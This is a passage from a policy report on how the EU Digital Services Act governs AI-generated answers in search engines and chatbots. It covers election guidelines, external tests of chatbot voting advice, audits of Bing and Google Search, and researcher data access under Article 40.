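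- **Advertising:** Give advertisers a way to label AI-generated material and require them to use it.
- **Detection:** Look for watermarks and similar signals, in cooperation with the companies that make the AI tools.
- **Media literacy:** Explain how generative AI works and how people can misuse it.

The Commission also recommends that every designated service help users reach official information on how and where to vote, for instance through a panel or a link. A search engine could follow that advice without generating an answer. The guidelines do not specify whether an assistant should answer electoral questions or decline them.

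### Chatbots as voting aids

Later tests have often covered whom to vote for, a harder question than how to vote. In October 2025, a week before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established tools that match voters to parties through fixed questionnaires. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

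The two parties were the far-right PVV, with about 30%, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the Christian democratic CDA and several other parties hardly ever came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. This is a serious fault in a voting aid, because a chatbot that reduces many parties to the best-known ones on the left and right will misdirect most people in between, even if it favours neither side overall.

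For Hungary's April 2026 election, researchers at Liberties used the questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting aid, to build five sets of beliefs, each matching one party exactly. They gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini 20 times each, ten times asking which party to choose and ten times asking for percentage matches, for 200 runs in total. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* reports that both systems often picked the wrong party. They usually recognised supporters of the governing party, Fidesz, but often directed supporters of Tisza, which won the election, to other parties. Identical prompts sometimes produced very different percentages.

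Both systems also tended to open with a disclaimer that they couldn't tell users how to vote, and then ranked the parties anyway. Simon argues that the disclaimer may make the advice seem more trustworthy, which is plausible, but the study did not measure how users reacted. This pattern shows a limit of point (c), since a provider can display a warning and still give the advice that the warning was supposed to qualify.

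Before the same election, the Hungarian fact-checking outlet Lakmusz asked the chatbots questions that contained misleading campaign claims and counted how often they repeated those claims. The table gives the results from Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections*.

| Chatbot | Answers with errors from Fidesz messages | Answers with errors from Tisza messages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 1 |
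| Copilot | None | 5 |
| Gemini | Half | 1 |
| Grok | 5 of 8 | 1 |

The table has too few answers per party to establish that any chatbot favours one party. It does show that a chatbot that handles one party's claims well may still handle the other's badly, so a provider that tested Copilot only on Fidesz messages would have found nothing wrong.

Other tests in 2026 had similar results. University of Copenhagen researchers used a Danish candidate questionnaire to test the most popular chatbots and found that all of them tended to favour certain parties (*Researchers*, 2026). *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026) compared five chatbots before the election in Saxony-Anhalt. SuperGrok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated the far-right AfD as the most effective future government on almost half of the economic and social indicators, relying mainly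 on the party's own material. The other four gave very different assessments, so results for one chatbot don't apply to the rest. In the UK, where the DSA doesn't apply, the think tank Demos found serious mistakes in chatbots' answers before the Scottish election, according to AInauten News' *ChatGPT and other AI bots made huge errors before Scottish election* (2026).

The guidelines did not apply to most of these products, so most of these results are not evidence of a DSA breach. Of the chatbots named here, only Grok was subject to the DSA's top-tier duties at the time, and only as part of X. The Commission suggests that other services take inspiration from the guidelines, but they have no duty to do so.

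### Tests of AI answers inside search

Google's AI Overviews are covered, and AlgorithmWatch tested when they appear for election searches and what they contain before the September 2026 elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Reuter (2026) reports in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* that Google's handling was opaque. The test comprised 4,480 searches, according to a summary by the consultancy Renascence, *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026). Overviews appeared for some queries but not for similar ones, and they drew on a narrow set of sources that relied heavily on YouTube, which Google owns.

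Spielkamp and Helming (2026) write in *KI und Demokratie* that some of Google's AI Overviews contained a kind of voting recommendation. Both work for AlgorithmWatch, which has filed a complaint against AI Overviews with the Bundesnetzagentur, so they have a position in the dispute. Google could answer the criticism fairly easily by publishing its rule for when an overview appears.

Researchers from AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich ran 192,976 searches on Google and Bing before a June 2026 Swiss referendum on limiting the country's population to 10 million. Some of the queries included the words "how to vote?" Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* reports that Google showed an AI summary for about half of the Google searches. The summaries contained about 940,000 citations, more than half of which went to 78 web addresses.

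Heavy reliance on a few pages suits some questions, such as those about postal voting, where the ideal summary would cite the same official page every time. But when summaries of arguments about immigration rely on a few dozen pages, the choice of those pages shapes what a large part of the electorate reads. Google may apply different settings in Switzerland because it is outside the EU.

### Refusing, redirecting and switching off

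Providers have responded to these risks mainly by blocking questions. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found that in June 2024, Gemini refused to answer questions about the European elections, Copilot refused only in English, and ChatGPT almost never refused. A careful provider would want the reverse of Copilot's pattern, since the Bing Chat test had found that answers were most accurate in English.

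Outside testing helped reduce that gap. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research during the 2024 German state elections substantially improved Copilot's safeguards in German.

A block may also cover only one way of reaching a model. AlgorithmWatch got answers about those elections from Gemini through the programming interface that lets other software connect to the model. According to AlgorithmWatch, Google replied that people normally use the app or website, where its own tests showed the block working. That is a fair defence of the consumer product, but it does not apply to people who use another company's app built on Gemini. By April 2026 the consumer block had evidently narrowed too, since Gemini was discussing Hungary's parties with testers.

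Google can take the equivalent measure in AI Overviews by showing no summary, and Bing can likewise withhold a generated answer and show ordinary results. According to AlgorithmWatch, Google has claimed not to show overviews for news or political topics, but the organisation easily obtained some by searching for information about the German government.

Democracy Reporting International has recommended that chatbots stop trying to answer electoral questions and instead send people to official websites. The main argument for this is that a missed vote can't be restored, and the main argument against it is that people do learn from chatbots. The UK's AI Security Institute found that around one in eight British voters used them for information around the 2024 general election. People who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine.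 In Germany, 24% of the 2,009 chatbot users surveyed for the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026) use chatbots to look for political information.

For a question about voting procedure, a provider could compare how many users would lose their vote if the assistant answered with how many would if it refused. Suppose 4% of answers about postal voting are wrong, and a quarter of the people who receive a wrong answer lose their vote as a result. Answering would then cause 1% of these users to lose their vote (0.04 × 0.25). If the assistant shows only a link to the electoral office, nobody gets a false deadline, but some people may give up. Refusing is better if fewer than 1% of users lose their vote that way. These percentages are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a service and which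 the European Commission recommends for judging mitigation measures.

The case for refusing to answer questions about voting weakens as models improve, because the error rate falls while about as many people give up after a refusal. In countries where the election authority publishes clear information, a short answer drawn from the official page, with a link, is probably already better than a refusal. Where rules vary by municipality or the official page is out of date, giving only the link is safer.

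Questions about candidates are different, because often no single official page answers them. Bing Chat sometimes failed to say who was standing in a Swiss canton even though the candidates had been announced. Refusing to answer such questions doesn't prevent missed deadlines, and it leaves voters without basic facts. The case for answering is weakest for requests for personal voting advice, given the Dutch and Hungarian results and because tools with a published method are available. Liberties proposes that assistants refrain from giving such advice unless they meet high standards of accuracy and consistency.

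Whichever rule a provider chooses, it should apply it evenly across languages and tell users about it. If an overview appears for one party's name but not another's, voters cannot tell whether Google intended the difference.

### Stress tests, the disinformation code and the Democracy Shield

Before some elections, regulators and companies hold stress tests to rehearse their response to invented incidents, such as a faked recording that spreads two days before the vote. The Commission's announcement of the guidelines, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission publishes guidelines for the mitigation of systemic risks online for elections*, included plans for a test in late April 2024. The Bundesnetzagentur held another with the Commission and large platforms in January 2025, about three weeks before Germany's federal election.

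A stress test can reveal that a company has no contact person on duty at the weekend, but it is poorly suited to measuring how many voters receive a wrong deadline from an AI summary, because that takes thousands of repeated queries. Regulators could add this measurement to the exercise and give the provider time to fix any faults before polling day.

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is a set of voluntary commitments by online services, advertising companies, fact-checkers and others. The guidelines draw heavily on its earlier version, a code of practice, which became a code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025. Since then, the yearly audits have also covered the commitments a designated service has accepted. Google and Microsoft have signed, but a company can still leave the code or decline particular commitments.

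During elections, the code's rapid response system lets fact-checkers and civil society groups alert companies to urgent problems. This works well for posts, because the company can open the post at its address, inspect it and remove it if necessary. A generated answer may appear on only one person's screen, and the next user may get a different one. An alert about a recurring error can still help, but the company then has to fix the retrieval or the model, which takes longer than removing a post.

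The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is a policy plan and did not alter Articles 34 and 35. In it, the Commission promised a protocol for incidents and crises under the DSA, an updated election toolkit for national coordinators, and guidance on the use of AI in elections. It also announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to help EU bodies and member states share information. Much of the plan concerns foreign interference and organised manipulation, so it would most clearly help AI search against campaigns that plant false pages for assistants to retrieve, and would help less when an assistant misreads an accurate page.

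### Who has checked compliance

Civil society groups have done most of the public checking of how far companies have followed the Commission's guidelines. Democracy Reporting International examined chatbots' answers about Germany's 2025 federal election partly for this purpose, and found them inconsistent and inaccurate.

The Commission offers to review a provider's election measures before or after a vote. The review is voluntary, relies on what the provider submits, and does not count as a full assessment of compliance. The Commission cited the guidelines when it requested information about Bing in 2024. It has not published a finding on whether AI answers in Google Search or Bing follow them.

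The safeguards in Google's 2025 risk report match several of the recommendations, but neither that report nor Microsoft's transparency reports include the accuracy on electoral questions, which providers should measure under point (e).

The European Commission recommends that, after each election, a provider write an internal review of whether it met its performance metrics and publish a version of it. The review could include how often the provider's assistant gave voters the wrong date. But the specific items the Commission lists, such as response times to flagged content and the reach of posts the company acted on, come from social media, and none concerns the accuracy of AI answers. A provider could therefore report every listed item and still leave out its assistant's errors. The Commission can require the full review in confidence and ask for the missing figure.

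## Independent audits of AI features

Google and Microsoft write their own risk assessments, and the DSA's main check on them is a yearly independent audit under Article 37. The auditor examines every duty that applies to the service, from contact points to risk mitigation, along with any commitments under codes of conduct. The audit covers AI answers mainly under Articles 34 and 35, which require services to assess and reduce systemic risks.

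### Who audits and what the auditor may see

The provider chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Before signing a contract, it must check that the firm is independent, follows professional ethics and knows enough about risk management and algorithms. The delegated regulation the European Commission adopted in October 2023 lets several firms share an audit. Each must be independent, but they can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists who test language models.

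The ban on auditors selling the provider other services covers advice on internal controls and even a one-off test of a content moderation system. A firm that tested Bing's AI filters for Microsoft last spring could not audit Bing this autumn. A firm that audits the provider's financial accounts is still eligible.

Before the audit starts, the provider must describe its internal controls, which are the processes and checks it uses to ensure compliance. It must also hand over its past and present measurements, the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance, and an explanation of the relevant algorithms. The auditor can then demand any data it needs, interview staff, enter premises and use the provider's testing environments. Outside testers have far less access. When Oumi tested AI Overviews, for example, it could not see everything that Google fed into Gemini, but an auditor could ask for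 it.

### From a legal duty to an opinion

For each obligation, the audit goes through roughly four steps:

1. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. This depends on how prone the service is to breaches, how likely the provider's controls are to miss an error, and how likely the audit itself is to miss one.
2. The auditor turns the obligation into an audit criterion, using the provider's benchmarks, and sets a materiality threshold. Deviations below the threshold are too small to affect the conclusion.
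3. The auditor examines the controls and other evidence, and runs tests where necessary.
4. The auditor reaches a conclusion on that obligation.

Some duties are easy to turn into audit criteria. Article 38 requires an option without profiling for each recommender system, so an auditor can check whether that option exists and works. Article 35 is harder because it requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures, and someone has to decide what each of those words means for an AI summary.

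A conclusion is positive if the provider complied and negative if it did not. It is "positive with comments" if the provider complied but the auditor criticises the provider's benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. The overall opinion matches the worst conclusion, so a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

The provider must reply within a month and is asked, in the reply template, to give a timetable and explain how each change achieves compliance.

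### What the rules require for algorithms

An auditor must always test the provider's internal controls. Under Article 10 of the delegated regulation, it must also analyse how the provider meets each obligation, including through its algorithms. But it only has to test the algorithms themselves if it has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary.

The recitals are more demanding than the articles. Recital 25 mentions applications based on "large-scale language models, such as chat functionalities", and recommends that the auditor first examine the provider's controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. Recital 30 lists possible tests, such as reproducing the provider's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, or trying to make it fail. Recitals guide interpretation but can't create duties that the articles leave out. So although the Commission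 evidently hoped for more, an auditor who finds the paperwork convincing can defend not testing the AI at all.

Two provisions in the European Commission's rules matter particularly for AI search. The auditor must examine whether the provider correctly identified new functions that needed a risk assessment before launch. The auditor must also assess whether mitigation measures are effective, partly by comparing how the provider addressed the risks before and after introducing the measures.

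Samples must represent the whole audited period and take account of changes to the service, such as Google's switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 in AI Overviews. Answers collected only in February 2026 would give auditors little evidence about the answers users got the previous summer.

### Deloitte's audit of Bing

The accounting firm Deloitte audited Bing for the period from 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, and Microsoft (2024) published the audit report. Bing had an AI chat feature throughout this period. In that time, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics reported that about 30% of the chat feature's answers about elections contained errors.

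Deloitte found that Bing complied with 27 of the 35 applicable obligations, in some cases with comments, and breached three. Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on the other five. The breaches, which made the overall opinion negative, concerned the option to turn off profiling and the public archive of advertisements.

Deloitte's conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive with comments. It read Bing's risk assessment and supporting documents, checked that the assessment covered every category of risk in Article 34, and recalculated the scores. It also reviewed Bing's policies for assessing new features. For Article 35, it checked that Bing had matched its measures to the DSA's list and that Bing's risk scores supported the reduction from inherent to residual risk.

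Recalculating scores catches arithmetic errors but not bad assumptions. If a company assumes its election filter stops three-quarters of false answers but it stops only half, the recalculated score will still match the company's. The auditor would have to test the filter to find the mistake.

Deloitte commented on this weakness in general terms. It found no formal controls for monitoring Bing's mitigation measures, including "metrics tracked, evaluated, reported", and recommended introducing them in January and February 2025. The recommendation would be useful for AI answers, because Microsoft names several metrics for its AI filters in its transparency reports but gives no values. But Deloitte did not connect the recommendation to AI. Its pages on Articles 34 and 35 mention Copilot only in definitions that list the titles of Bing's terms of use.

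Deloitte tested compliance with Article 38 more directly. It inspected the code of Bing's recommender systems, tried the opt-out switches, and reported that one of three systems that used profiling had lacked an opt-out until the last day of the audited period. Deloitte was evidently able to test software when compliance was a yes-or-no question.

In a much broader caveat near the start of the report, Deloitte says it gives no assurance about how Microsoft designs, runs or monitors Bing's algorithmic systems. This is hard to reconcile with its favourable conclusion on Article 35, because the classifiers used to decide when to withhold an AI answer are algorithmic systems. Without assurance that these classifiers work, Deloitte's conclusion is mostly an assessment of documents.

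Microsoft's management accepted the three breaches and promised to fix them. It conceded that its first-year processes had lacked depth and maturity, and asked the EU to clarify some requirements.

Bing received another negative overall opinion in the next round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from 2025, including those for both search engines, and counts 19 negative overall opinions. The exceptions were Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and Stripchat.

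### EY's audits of Google Search

Google hired another accounting firm, EY, which signed the first-round report on YouTube, Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2024). EY audited all five of Google's designated services again in 2025. Google's *PDF Download Center* offers a separate audit report for each service and one joint reply.

The second audit covers June 2024 to May 2025, which includes the first months of AI Overviews in the EU. Google's joint reply, the *DSA Audit Implementation Report 2025* (2025), states that EY's conclusions on the main duties in Articles 34 and 35 were "positive with comments" for all five services. These duties account for 15 of EY's 26 such findings across Google's services.

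Search still received a negative opinion overall. All of EY's open recommendations for Search concern Articles 34 and 35, where EY found no breach, so the negative finding must relate to a fault that Google fixed during the audit.

| | Bing, first audit | Google Search, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Deloitte | EY |
| Audited period | 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024 | 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025 |
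| Overall opinion | Negative | Negative |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Positive with comments | Positive with comments |
| Materiality threshold for these articles | None | Controls must work for 95% of the period; errors may not exceed 5% |
| Comment most relevant to AI | Monitor whether mitigation measures work | State whether a new function changes the overall risk |

EY's 5% limit applies to errors against the audit criteria, not to wrong AI answers. A criterion might only require that Google complete its risk assessment on time and document its reasons. Similarly, under the 95% rule, a control would fail if it did not work for 19 days over a full year.

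Google's pages on these recommendations mention neither AI Overviews nor generative AI. One recommendation concerns Google's list of possible harms, which includes the risk that "an application or service" is not of adequate quality across languages. EY asked Google to make clear that this refers to applications available on the designated service, not the service itself. With that clarification, the item would not cover AI summaries that work well in English but badly in Maltese, though other items on the list may still cover them.

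EY also recommended two changes to Google's template for "off-cycle" risk assessments, which Google carries out before launching a major new function. EY wanted the template to state whether the function affected the service's overall inherent risk or preparedness, and to address the factors in Article 34(2), such as algorithms and data practices. MLex's *Google's AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025) reported that Google filed an off-cycle assessment for AI Overviews before the EU launch. The launch fell within EY's audited period.

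The old template apparently did not require Google to state whether a new feature made Search riskier overall, which is surprising for a document meant to inform a launch decision. EY may have had other launches in mind, since it made the same comments about all five services. Google agreed to both changes, and EY recommended completing them by 28 February 2026. The third audit period begins on 1 June 2025, so it includes months under the old template and, if Google met that date, months under the new one.

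Another recommendation shows how long it can take for an auditor to check a company's response to a comment. EY wanted Google to document its risk scores well enough for an auditor to recalculate them. The recommended timeframe began on 30 September 2024, long before the second audited period ended in May 2025, so EY had probably raised the problem in the first audit. Google replied that by 28 August 2025 it had improved its explanations for the 2025 assessment. Because this was after the second audited period, the improvement has to be checked in the third audit, about two years after the comment. Google changed the model behind AI Overviews in the meantime.

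### Checking the process and checking the answers

An auditor could ask whether Google has a sound process for assessing the risks of AI Overviews, or whether the answers themselves are safe enough. Deloitte's work on Articles 34 and 35 dealt almost entirely with process, as do EY's recommendations.

Process audits can reveal that nobody is responsible for a risk, or that a company launched a feature before anyone had signed the assessment. But even excellent records don't guarantee that the assistant is reliable.

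To check the answers, an auditor would have to collect a large number of them. Taking voting deadlines as an example, it could proceed as follows:

- Draw questions at random from real searches in each language. This would meet Google's objection that the quiz questions in Oumi's test don't resemble what people look for.
- Define an error in advance, including how to treat an answer that is correct but lacks a supporting source.
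- Collect answers at several points in the year, especially before and after a model change.
- Have people grade the answers, with a second person checking some of the grades.
- Run the same questions with a safeguard switched off, to measure what it contributes.

An auditor can test an assistant's error rate with a manageable number of answers. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, the probability of finding no error in 299 randomly chosen answers is about 5% (0.99 to the power of 299). An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Repeating this in the EU's 24 official languages takes 7,176 answers, or about 240 hours of grading at two minutes each. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995 answers per language, again with no errors. The sample needs to cover different questions, because asking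 one question 299 times would measure the error rate for that question only.

The test with a safeguard switched off would provide the evidence that recalculating scores cannot. If the assistant gets 160 of 1,000 election questions wrong without its filter and 40 wrong with it, the filter removes three-quarters of the errors and the company's rating is justified. (These numbers are invented.)

A measured error rate still wouldn't show whether the answers are safe enough. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for film release dates but not for voting deadlines, and the DSA sets no limit for either. The Commission's election guidelines recommend that providers measure accuracy but set no target. Model evaluations under the AI Act wouldn't answer that question either, because they concern the underlying model rather than its answers in a search product.

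The existing rules already allow such an audit. The auditor has the necessary access, and the delegated regulation requires it to assess whether measures are effective. The auditor probably could not do that for an AI filter without looking at any answers.

### Criticisms of the audits

The most obvious criticism is that the auditor depends on the provider for its fee and for next year's contract. The Commission's rules forbid the provider from influencing the choice of tests, samples or conclusions, and the auditor must annex the contract to its report, but the provider still picks the auditor. An auditor that stays for a second year, as EY did in 2025, must also examine whether the provider met its audit duties in the first. This means reviewing its own earlier audit, and it must explain how it remained objective.

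Auditors do criticise their clients. KPMG found remarks in every first-round report, and most overall opinions in the second round were negative. The firms have been toughest on clear procedural faults. In 2025, the largest number of negative conclusions concerned Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported. Articles 34 and 35 had among the most "positive with comments" conclusions. These milder conclusions could reflect leniency towards a paying client, but an entirely independent auditor would also hesitate to find a breach of a standard that nobody has defined.

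A more serious problem for AI answers is that the audited company helps write the criteria. In the Bing audit, Microsoft defined "critical impact", the trigger for a risk assessment before launch, as "significant or particularly great impact or effect", which merely restates the term. Its definition of "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures explains when a measure is reasonable and proportionate but not when it is effective, which matters most for an AI filter.

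In the recitals, the Commission explains that companies supply benchmarks as a basis for the criteria, but auditors design their own methods and can criticise a weak benchmark. But such criticism alone leads only to a "positive with comments" conclusion. Google, for example, describes hallucinations as "very rare" in its risk report. If it used that as its benchmark, an auditor could object to the wording and still conclude that Google complied.

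KPMG attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to the articles' "broad and subjective interpretation" and sees a need for further guidance. It also found that the audit reports were inconsistent in disclosing how auditors had tested each obligation, and that companies still needed to improve how they assess new products and functions. Clearer criteria would make audits easier for accounting firms such as KPMG to sell and defend, and would also let the Commission compare search engines.

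Deloitte justifies its caveats by saying that risk assessments rely on judgement and may miss unprecedented events, and that algorithms may not operate consistently. Both points are true, but the possibility of inconsistent operation is a better reason to run tests than to withhold assurance.

Commission investigations also leave gaps in the audits. In 2025, auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because so many investigations were under way. X received a negative overall opinion for the same reason, even though its auditor had made no negative finding on any single obligation. If the Commission opened proceedings over AI answers, the next audit might reach no conclusion about them.

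Google, by contrast, complains that the audits are too harsh. EY found that Google's five services had complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, yet gave all five a negative overall opinion. Google calls this a "binary standard" that hides how well each service complies. Google has a point, since a missing translation can lead to the same overall opinion as a failure to assess election risks. But the 94% figure has a similar flaw, because it counts the duty to provide a contact address the same as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

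The European Commission describes audits as one of several sources of information for regulators. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect audit if another source covers what the auditor leaves out.

### ChatGPT's first audit

For a newly designated service, the audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the provider, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of the period's start. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, so its first audit report is due around the start of January 2028. The shopping platform Temu, designated in May 2024, had a similar schedule. KPMG had found no published audit of Temu by December 2025, but the three months allowed for publication had probably not run out.

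OpenAI may have considerable influence over what the auditor examines. Microsoft's management determined which obligations applied to Bing, and Deloitte gave no opinion on management's legal determinations. EY's report on Google Play (Google, 2025) also lists management's determinations. If OpenAI decides that ordinary chat is not a "related system" of ChatGPT's search feature, an auditor working on similar terms might leave those conversations out.

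An auditor of ChatGPT will find it harder to avoid assessing AI than Deloitte did with Bing. Bing is a conventional search engine with an AI feature, so Deloitte could write at length about other parts of it, such as its advertising archive and profiling controls. In ChatGPT, a language model writes every answer, so a caveat like Deloitte's, which excluded algorithmic systems from the auditor's assurance, would exclude most of the product.

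## Researchers' access to data on AI answers

Google and Microsoft have not published error rates for their AI answers, but Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers request such figures. It provides one route to data that is already public and another to data that only the company can see.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Open since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
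| Where to apply | The provider | A Digital Services Coordinator |
| Affiliation | Not required | A university or other research organisation |
| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, plus judging how well mitigation measures work |
| Example | The overview that appears when a researcher types a query | The share of users who clicked a link after seeing that overview |

Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires researchers using either route to data to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what the project needs. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, expects them to consider first whether public data would be enough, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

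### From application to data

For public data, the DSA requires access "without undue delay" and sets few other steps. Access to non-public data involves a formal legal procedure, most of it in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. The researchers apply through the Commission's online portal. They can choose the coordinator in the provider's country or the one in their own, which makes an initial assessment and passes the file on. For Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision.
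2. The coordinator has 80 working days to vet the application. Besides the conditions above, it checks the researchers' affiliation, the purpose of the project and their commitment to publish the results free of charge. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.
3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the provider a "reasoned request". This is a formal demand that specifies the data, the form of access, and the dates on which access starts and ends. An overview of it appears on the portal.
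4. The provider has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.
5. A provider that disagrees with this decision has five working days to ask for mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to start and at most 40 to finish. The provider pays, the coordinator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.
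6. The provider gives access and notifies the coordinator within three working days.

If steps two to five all take their full time, they last about 33 weeks.

The coordinator also decides how the researchers access the data. It can have the provider send them a copy or require a secure processing environment, a controlled system where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The environment's operator must log every access and supply enough computing power. The provider must also hand over documentation, including changelogs. For AI Overviews, a changelog could show when Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, which outside testers have had to work out themselves.

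Researchers can't easily ask for data they don't know exists, so each provider must publish a catalogue of the data it holds. The catalogue should reflect the risks in the provider's own assessments, including those it made before launching a feature. Google's catalogue should therefore include data relevant to the assessment it filed for AI Overviews. Researchers may also ask for data that is not in the catalogue, and they may need to. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS considers the catalogues superficial so far, according to notes on her keynote (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

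### AlgorithmWatch's request about AI Overviews

On 29 October 2025, the day the procedure opened, AlgorithmWatch applied for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay in Google Search and read the AI Overview. The organisation sent the application to the Bundesnetzagentur in its home country, Germany.

Legally, the request had to concern a systemic risk, and a publisher's lost income is not one in itself. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that because the overviews appear above the links, fewer people visit the sites of newspapers and expert organisations. Those sites lose income, and producing reliable information may stop being viable. Readers are then left with an AI tool that, in AlgorithmWatch's tests that September, still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor. Media pluralism is one of the fundamental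 rights listed in Article 34, so this argument brings the request within Article 40.

The data would fill a gap, because Google rated its risk to media pluralism as low without publishing any traffic figures, and the best experiment on lost clicks used only people in the United States. But the numbers AlgorithmWatch described would not be enough on their own to show that overviews reduce clicks, because people who see an overview may be asking simpler questions and might have clicked less anyway. Google's own A/B tests would separate the effect of the overview from the effect of the question, and the delegated regulation includes the results of such tests among the data that researchers can request.

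As of 16 September 2026, AlgorithmWatch had requested data on AI Overviews but appears not to have been granted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that month that it was "already using" vetted access to study them, but AlgorithmWatch's own announcements describe only a request. Only Coimisiún na Meán can send Google a reasoned request to give researchers data, and the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* reported in 2026 that the regulator had not yet used this power. According to Bruns, Weller said on 16 September that no Article 40(4) application had been approved.

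The 80 working days ended in the second half of February 2026, so Coimisiún na Meán has probably either extended the deadline or refused the application. It may have examined AlgorithmWatch's independence, because the organisation had joined media industry organisations in a complaint about AI Overviews. But the condition requires independence from commercial interests, and AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit, so campaigning against a product should not disqualify it.

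AlgorithmWatch had already requested data about chatbots ahead of the European Parliament elections. It did so on 17 February 2024, when vetted access was originally supposed to start, but the detailed rules were not ready. The procedure opened 20 months later, long after the vote.

### Applications made, approved and refused

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media platforms. The Commission listed AI features among the main topics, alongside illegal content and advertising transparency, but did not say how many applications concerned AI or search engines. It said the applications were still being assessed.

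Researchers have submitted far fewer applications than they had planned. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers in the second quarter of 2025, and 103 intended to apply within the first 12 months. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*. At the pace of the first seven months, a full year would bring about 84. Some researchers may be waiting to see whether anyone succeeds.

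At least one application has failed. Researchers at two Dutch universities requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them explain in *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) that they applied on 28 October 2025, when the portal became available, and were rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. One was proof that they worked at their universities, which they failed because their documents were not in English or Irish, the languages the Irish coordinator accepts.

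The pair blame themselves for some of this and advise others to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. That is sensible for a large university, but a small non-profit studying AI answers may have none of these people. Language had already been a problem in 2024, when Halil and colleagues sent test requests to all 27 national coordinators and one authority refused to consider requests outside its national language. None of the 27 requests produced meaningful data, although the detailed rules did not exist yet.

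Companies vary widely in how often they approve researchers' applications for access to public data. X rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to a tracker that Bruns described in March 2026. These shares are approximate because the tracker relies on researchers to report their own results.

### Enforcement against X and others

The Commission has enforced only the public route so far. Of the €120 million it fined X in December 2025, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe the Commission's findings in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, using a copy of the decision that a US congressional committee released. Both have a stake in the subject, since Oliver Marsh heads AlgorithmWatch's technology research and LK Seiling coordinates a project on data access.

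X had no defined process for applications during the first five months of the duty, and it granted none in that time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application for a different reason. It also rejected researchers because they had no affiliation or lived outside the EU, neither of which is a valid reason under Article 40(12).

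Two other findings matter more for AI answers. The Commission decided that charging researchers for access, without a free alternative, unlawfully restricts research. It also decided that a provider can't use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data. Researchers don't need permission first, and if the provider blocks them, they can show that they qualify and ask it to unblock them. The Commission found no breach over how long X's access for researchers lasted. It gave X until mid-April 2026 to produce an action plan.

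The European Commission has opened several other proceedings over public data and accepted commitments from AliExpress. None of these cases concerns a search engine. For non-public data, providers must already publish a data catalogue and a contact point, but they don't have to hand over data until a coordinator sends them a reasoned request.

Going to court has been no quicker. Democracy Reporting International and GFF, a German civil rights organisation, sued X for public data they needed before an election. The election passed without a ruling on the merits, and the two groups had to declare the matter closed, so the court had only the costs left to decide.

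### Collecting answers that have no public page

AI answers vary between users and between runs, and they have no URL. A post on X, by contrast, shows the same text to every researcher who opens it. Researchers can save the answers to their own searches but can't look up what other people received.

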